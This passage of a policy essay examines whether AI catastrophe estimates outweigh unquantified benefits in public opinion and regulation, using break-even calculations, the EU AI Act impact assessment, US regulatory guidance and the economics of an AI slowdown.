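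The affect heuristic could still support the premise, though there is little evidence that it does. Catastrophe estimates may give people a bad feeling about AI in general, which they express by worrying about jobs. The first headline experiment offers slight evidence for this, since reading about extinction also raised the rating of AI's ability to cause current harms by 0.18 points. The increase was smaller in the third experiment and no longer significant after correction.

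Asking people whether they have heard of p(doom) wouldn't show whether estimates of catastrophe make them more worried about AI. Those who have heard of it might be more worried because of the number, or they might have found it because they were already worried. Polls taken before and after a widely reported estimate would be more useful, though a round of layoffs in the same month could also make people more worried.

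Surveys that ask the public and experts the same question can at least show whether the public is unusually gloomy. When Karger and colleagues asked about economic growth in a world of rapid AI progress, the public's median forecast was higher than the economists' and lower than the AI experts'. But growth is only one of the benefits, and someone can expect an economic boom while doubting that ordinary people will gain from it.

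### The experiment that would isolate the effect

To test the premise properly, researchers would have to vary the numbers on each side independently, as Chang and colleagues did with the software engineers. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment about AI.

An experiment could use a short article about whether to release a powerful AI now or in five years. In the article, releasing it now carries a 10% risk of extinction and a 60% chance of halving cancer deaths by 2050. Waiting lowers these probabilities to 5% and 40%. Each participant would read one of four randomly assigned versions and then say which policy they prefer.

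| | Benefits in words | Benefits in numbers |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk in words** | No numbers | Numbers for the benefits only |
| **Risk in numbers** | Numbers for the risk only | Numbers for both |

The phrases would have to mean the same as the percentages, or the researchers would be testing different claims. They could print a key next to the article that defines "very unlikely" as 5%. The hotel and promotion experiments suggest that people who see numbers only for the risk would be the most likely to choose to wait, and people who see them only for the benefits would be the least likely. If the risk-only group made much the same choices as the group with no numbers, that would be evidence against the premise, at least for this kind of decision.

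About 1,600 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. The total, 6,400, is fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited. It would also be worth asking participants to rate the risk and the benefits separately, to see whether a number for one changes their view of the other, and repeating the questions a month later.

A few more groups would make the results much more useful. One could read about a risk of 1% instead of 10%, to test whether a small number reassures people. Another could read about a particular patient whose life the AI might save, to test whether a vivid promise influences people as much as a percentage does.

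A last group could read about the risk with no mention of benefits. Much of the public may be in this position, since journalists writing about p(doom) have no particular reason to mention progress against cancer. If this group alone showed unusually strong support for waiting, journalists could correct the bias by mentioning the benefits in a sentence or two, even without a good estimate of them.

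## Whether the imbalance distorts policy

A government that regulates AI usually has to write down what its rules would cost and what they would achieve, whereas a newspaper reader can react to a 10% risk of extinction however they like. Regulators have been doing this for about forty years, often with numbers for only the costs or only the benefits, and they have methods for handling the missing numbers. If the argument about bias applies to governments, we would expect officials to lean toward the side with numbers despite these methods, and we would expect that side to be catastrophe.

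### How regulators treat effects they can't price

American agencies follow Circular A-4, the guidance on regulatory analysis from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews major regulations for the president. OMB issued the circular in 2003 and updated it in November 2023. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, agencies had to use the new version for proposed rules from March 2024 and for the remaining final rules from January 2025. The president then ordered OMB to revoke the update and reinstate the 2003 version (White House, 2025), which OMB did in February 2025.

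The simplest way to handle an effect without a price is to list it. An agency writes "lower risk of catastrophic misuse" next to a table of costs in dollars and leaves its superiors to decide how much the lower risk matters. Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) describes the view that this weighing is a value judgment for the president and his appointees. They do make the final decision, but a list gives them little basis for it.

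Officials may also ignore effects that have no estimate. The Center for Effective Government's *Comments on OMB's Guidelines for Cost-Benefit Analysis* complained that benefits nobody could express in money had been "essentially ignored". It objected to proposed guidelines that would let such effects tip a close decision but not serve as "trump cards", especially when the measured effects overwhelmingly favored another option. The group expected agencies to conclude that they should put a monetary value on anything they wanted to count. This expectation applies the third premise of the argument about bias to civil servants.

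Besides listing effects that have no price, analysts can give a low and a high value for them, or work out how large they would have to be to change the decision. The 2003 circular recommends the second method, called break-even or threshold analysis, when such effects are likely to be important. Jones and Bostrom used the same idea to find an acceptable risk of extinction.

### A rule that delays an AI by a year

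Suppose American regulators are considering a rule that makes a company test a new AI for a year before releasing it. The testing costs $1 billion, and Americans lose a year's use of the AI, worth $50 billion to them. Both figures are invented, though $50 billion is less than a third of what Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues estimated that today's chatbots are worth to American users each year.

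In return, the rule lowers the chance of extinction by some unknown amount. There are about 340 million Americans, and at $10 million a life, the standard figure that Jones uses, losing all of them would cost $3,400 trillion. The rule's $51 billion cost is 0.0015% of that, so the rule is worth its cost if a year of testing lowers the risk of extinction by at least 0.0015 percentage points, or about one chance in 67,000.

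The threshold is this low because the calculation assumes that the AI would have saved no lives during the year. It rises quickly if the AI would have saved any.

| What Americans lose in a year of delay | Cost | Reduction in extinction risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| Testing costs and use of the AI | $51 billion | 0.0015 percentage points |
| The same, plus 20,000 lives the AI would have saved | $251 billion | 0.0074 percentage points |
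| The same, plus 3 million lives, roughly every death in a year | About $30 trillion | 0.9 percentage points |

The last row is close to Barnett's result of 0.83 points for each year of a pause because it is based on his assumption that AI would prevent all deaths from the day it arrived. The threshold in that row is nearly 600 times the one in the first row, and only the benefit differs between them. So even a method designed to work without a number for safety needs a decent estimate of what the AI would do for people.

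Bounding the effect has a similar problem. If the agency thinks testing would lower the risk by between 0.001 and 0.1 percentage points, the rule is worth between $34 billion and $3.4 trillion, a range that runs from less than its $51 billion cost to far more.

Published catastrophe estimates are of limited use to the agency, which needs to know how much the rule would *change* the risk. The median AI researcher's answer of 10% gives only the level of risk, and it could be right whether testing removes half of that risk or none of it. However many such estimates there are, an official can't put them into the table without also having an estimate of how well the rule works, and very few people have published one.

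Break-even analysis can also justify too many rules. When the threshold is one in 67,000, an official could defend almost any rule, even one requiring data centers to hang safety posters, because nobody could prove that its chance of preventing extinction was lower. Officials first need some evidence about how a rule would reduce the risk. For the testing rule, that might be a record of companies fixing dangerous abilities that tests had found in earlier models.

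### What the EU counted

In the *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) for the European Union's proposed AI Act, the European Commission gave figures for the law's costs but not its benefits. It estimated that compliance would cost between €100 million and €500 million by 2025, and that verification could cost another 2–5% of investment in high-risk AI. It wrote that the law would reduce risks to citizens' safety and fundamental rights, give companies legal certainty and promote trust.

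In the full assessment, the European Commission showed how it had arrived at the cost of compliance.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Data, documentation and information requirements for one AI system | About €10,000 |
| What remains after subtracting things companies would do anyway | €6,000–7,000 |
| Share of the €170,000 that an average system costs to develop | 4–5% |
| That share of the €65 billion Europeans might invest in AI in 2025 | About €3 billion |
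| The part that falls on high-risk systems, 5–15% of the total | €100–500 million |

A reader who checks this will find that "4–5%" is a little high, since €6,000–7,000 is 3.5–4.1% of €170,000. The €65 billion is also the higher of two market forecasts, and the other is about half as large. The Commission mostly erred toward overstating the cost to developers, and described its method as giving a theoretical maximum. But the total leaves out the €5,000–8,000 a year that a company using a high-risk system might spend on human oversight.

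The Commission wanted to "minimize the risks of death, injury and material damages", but in the safety section of the same assessment it didn't estimate how many deaths or injuries the law would prevent. It compared the options only in words, saying for example that rules for all AI systems should bring greater safety benefits than rules for high-risk ones.

A break-even analysis would have been easy to add. Compliance and verification would cost at most roughly €600 million a year. If a life is valued at, say, €5 million, the law would break even by preventing 120 deaths a year, or an equivalent amount of injury and discrimination. Officials and critics could then have debated whether the law was likely to prevent that much harm.

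So the imbalance seems to reverse, at least partly, when governments regulate. Compliance has a price because companies pay people to do the paperwork, whereas an accident that didn't happen involves no payment. The Commission wrote that AI could improve diagnosis, personalize education and help people with disabilities, but it gave no figures for these benefits, just as it gave none for safety. It quantified only things that people buy and sell, probably without meaning to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* shows a trace of this pattern too, since it is devoted to risk but gives percentages for how much AI raises productivity.

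The one large benefit figure in the full assessment favors regulation. The Commission cited an analysis in which a common EU framework on AI ethics, compared with separate national ones, could add €294.9 billion to GDP and 4.6 million jobs by 2030. That is nearly 500 times the €600 million, but the ratio is unreliable because the analysis estimated the potential of a general framework, and the Commission's law might deliver only some of it. Still, the figure weakens the idea that economic numbers always count against safety rules, since an official who looked only at the numbers in the full assessment would have approved the law even without caring about safety.

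### Did the numbers decide anything?

The Commission considered binding rules for every AI system, which it estimated would cost around €3 billion in 2025, plus €1–3 billion for verification. It chose instead to have binding rules only for high-risk systems and voluntary codes of conduct for the rest. It may have rejected the broader rules because it had put a monetary figure on their costs but not on their safety benefits. The decision could equally have been sensible, because the additional systems were less dangerous and the Commission expected smaller gains from regulating them.

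Elsewhere, the Commission imagined recruitment software that is profitable only if its developer doesn't have to stop it from discriminating against women. It wrote that, in such a case, the right not to suffer discrimination prevails over the loss of economic activity. It didn't put a monetary value on that right and didn't seem to think it needed to.

The overall decision is also some evidence against the premise. The only effects of the law that the executive summary quantified were burdens, and the Commission recommended the law anyway. But €500 million is only about one euro per EU resident, so the figure may have reassured readers more than it alarmed them. The Commission may also have decided to regulate before anyone calculated the figures, and officials assessing their own proposal have little reason to include numbers that would lead to its rejection.

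Catastrophe estimates played no visible part. The executive summary doesn't mention extinction, and the systems that worried the Commission included recruitment software and facial recognition in public places. A p(doom) estimate, whether 5% or 50%, would not have helped the Commission decide what documents the maker of recruitment software should keep. Laws that rest on a published probability of extinction are hard to find, though some may exist.

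### Costs without benefits in the United States

The order that restored the 2003 circular also created a ten-for-one rule, under which an agency that proposes a new regulation has to identify ten existing ones to eliminate. The White House told OMB to standardize how agencies estimate regulatory costs for this purpose. An AI safety rule would count as a new regulation however many lives it saved, unless it qualified for an exemption. The procedure itself creates this lean toward costs, regardless of how officials react to numbers.

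A dispute over air pollution shows what can happen when an agency stops putting a dollar value on benefits. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule on emissions from gas turbines. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) reports that the agency announced it would stop expressing the health benefits of cleaner air in dollars while it looked for better techniques, though it would still estimate how much pollution its rules prevented. The EPA argued that the dollar figures had implied more certainty than was justified.

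The EPA may be right that some of its figures were too precise, and Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar complaint about extinction probabilities. But dropping the EPA's figures leaves costs in dollars and benefits in tons of pollution. If officials behave like the people in Chang and colleagues' experiments, who favored whichever side had numbers even when the number was a range, they will now pay more attention to cost. A wide range for health benefits would have avoided false certainty and still let officials compare benefits with costs.

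The legal consequences may be smaller than the headlines suggested. The Mondaq article explains that Congress told the EPA to set air standards without weighing industry's costs against the dollar value of health benefits, so the agency must issue standards even without that figure. A legislature worried about AI could do the same, for instance by banning the release of any system that fails a certain test, regardless of the benefits lost to delay. The lack of an estimate for those benefits would then matter much less to the regulator, though it would still matter to legislators when they chose the test.

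### Pricing a slowdown

The same arithmetic applies to the 2026 calls for slower AI development, including the "Pacing the Frontier" letter and Amodei's "We Must Pace the Frontier". Supporters and opponents of a slowdown both need to estimate how much benefit it would delay and how much harm it would prevent.

The cost of a slowdown is easy to estimate roughly. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expected rapid AI progress to add about one percentage point to annual growth by the late 2040s. If a one-year slowdown delayed that extra growth by a year, output would be about 1% lower in every later year. In a $30 trillion economy, that is $300 billion a year. At the 5% discount rate Benjamin Jones and Summers used, the total loss would be worth about $6 trillion today.

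If we divide by $3,400 trillion again, we find that the slowdown has to lower the risk of extinction by at least 0.18 percentage points to be worth it. This is close to the 0.17% a year that Charles Jones's first model gives for the same amount of growth. If AI would also have saved 300,000 American lives during the year, the threshold rises to about 0.26 points.

Unlike the calculation for the testing rule, this one depends heavily on whose catastrophe estimate an official believes. Suppose a slowdown would remove a tenth of the risk. If the risk is 10%, as the AI researchers estimate, that is a reduction of one percentage point, several times what is needed to make up for the lost growth. If the risk is 0.38%, as the superforecasters estimate, the reduction is 0.038 points, which is far too small. On the superforecasters' estimate, a one-year slowdown would have to remove almost half of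 the risk to make up for the lost growth.

Officials can therefore oppose a slowdown without dismissing the risk of extinction. An official might accept the 10% but expect foreign companies to go ahead if American ones held back, so that the slowdown would remove less than a fiftieth of the risk. That's a respectable argument, but its claim about how much the risk would change needs evidence just as much as a claim that the slowdown would work. An official who says only that the benefits are too great to delay has, at best, supplied the $6 trillion and left out the value of reducing the risk.

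People who call for a slowdown can make the matching mistake by quoting a 10% risk as though a year's delay would remove all of it.

### Who speaks for the benefits

The fourth premise of the argument about bias is that no other influence offsets that of catastrophe estimates. For governments, this is probably the weakest of the four premises. A company that would lose money from a delay has a strong incentive to tell ministers, and can hire lobbyists to do it. Ministers also care about jobs, tax revenue and rival countries. They can see that a new industry is growing and that voters use its products without reading a model of AI's benefits.

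There is some evidence of this in the EU consultation. Industry and public authorities agreed with limiting the binding rules to high-risk systems, while citizens and civil society groups were more likely to disagree. The European Commission recommended the limit. That is the opposite of what one would expect if fear of AI dominated the process, though it doesn't prove that companies decided the outcome, because the Commission had its own reasons for the limit and public authorities also supported it.

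The companies weren't simply fighting regulation, either. More than three quarters of them didn't explicitly mention its cost, according to the European Commission, and only 16% of small and medium-sized businesses thought existing law was sufficient. A safety law can serve companies' commercial interests, and some may have wanted clear rules so that customers would trust their products and be more willing to buy them.

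The usual reply is that companies represent their own gains and not the public's, which can be very different. Suppose a drug-design AI would bring its maker $3 billion a year, $2 billion of it from customers who leave competitors. Patients would gain $10 billion in better health. The maker will lobby as though $3 billion were at stake, and the competitors may lobby against it to protect their $2 billion. The patients have the most to gain, but most of them don't yet know that they will get sick, so they won't lobby.

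Lobbying therefore gives a government a poor estimate of what AI is worth. It exaggerates gains that companies make at one another's expense and leaves out many benefits they can't charge for, so no one can tell from the number of lobbyists whether a five-year pause would be a tragedy.

The reply is a weak defense of the fourth premise, though, because other influences can offset the catastrophe numbers without being accurate. A government could hear far too much about office software and nothing about malaria, and still give AI's benefits at least as much weight overall as a careful estimate would.

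The public's interest in avoiding a catastrophe has the same problem. If humanity died out, a company's owners would lose their lives and their money, but their loss would be tiny compared with everyone else's, so they have too little reason to prevent it. Safety groups and worried researchers, who have no product to sell, speak for everyone else. Future generations have no voice in either debate, though they could benefit from the cures and would never exist after an extinction.

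### Which way policy leans

The bias argument predicts that governments will restrict AI more than they would if they had equally good estimates of its harms and benefits. Little in these official documents supports that. When agencies do formal analysis, the firmest numbers are usually for a rule's costs, and p(doom) can't be used in the calculation because it doesn't include how much the rule would change the risk. American procedure now puts any new regulation at a further disadvantage. If missing numbers bias regulators at all, the result is more likely to be regulation that is too lenient.

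The evidence for that is limited too. The EU assessment covers one law, which the Commission proposed in 2021 and which concerned discrimination and product safety much more than the end of humanity. Pricing the law's costs but not its safety benefits may have led to a weaker law than the public interest required. But the Commission still chose to regulate, and nobody knows what it would have done with a good estimate of deaths avoided.

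Heads of government might decide to pause AI within days of an accident, on the basis of speeches and headlines, without a cost-benefit analysis. A widely quoted 10% chance of catastrophe could influence them much more than it would a regulatory agency, and they would have no comparable figure for the lives that AI might save.
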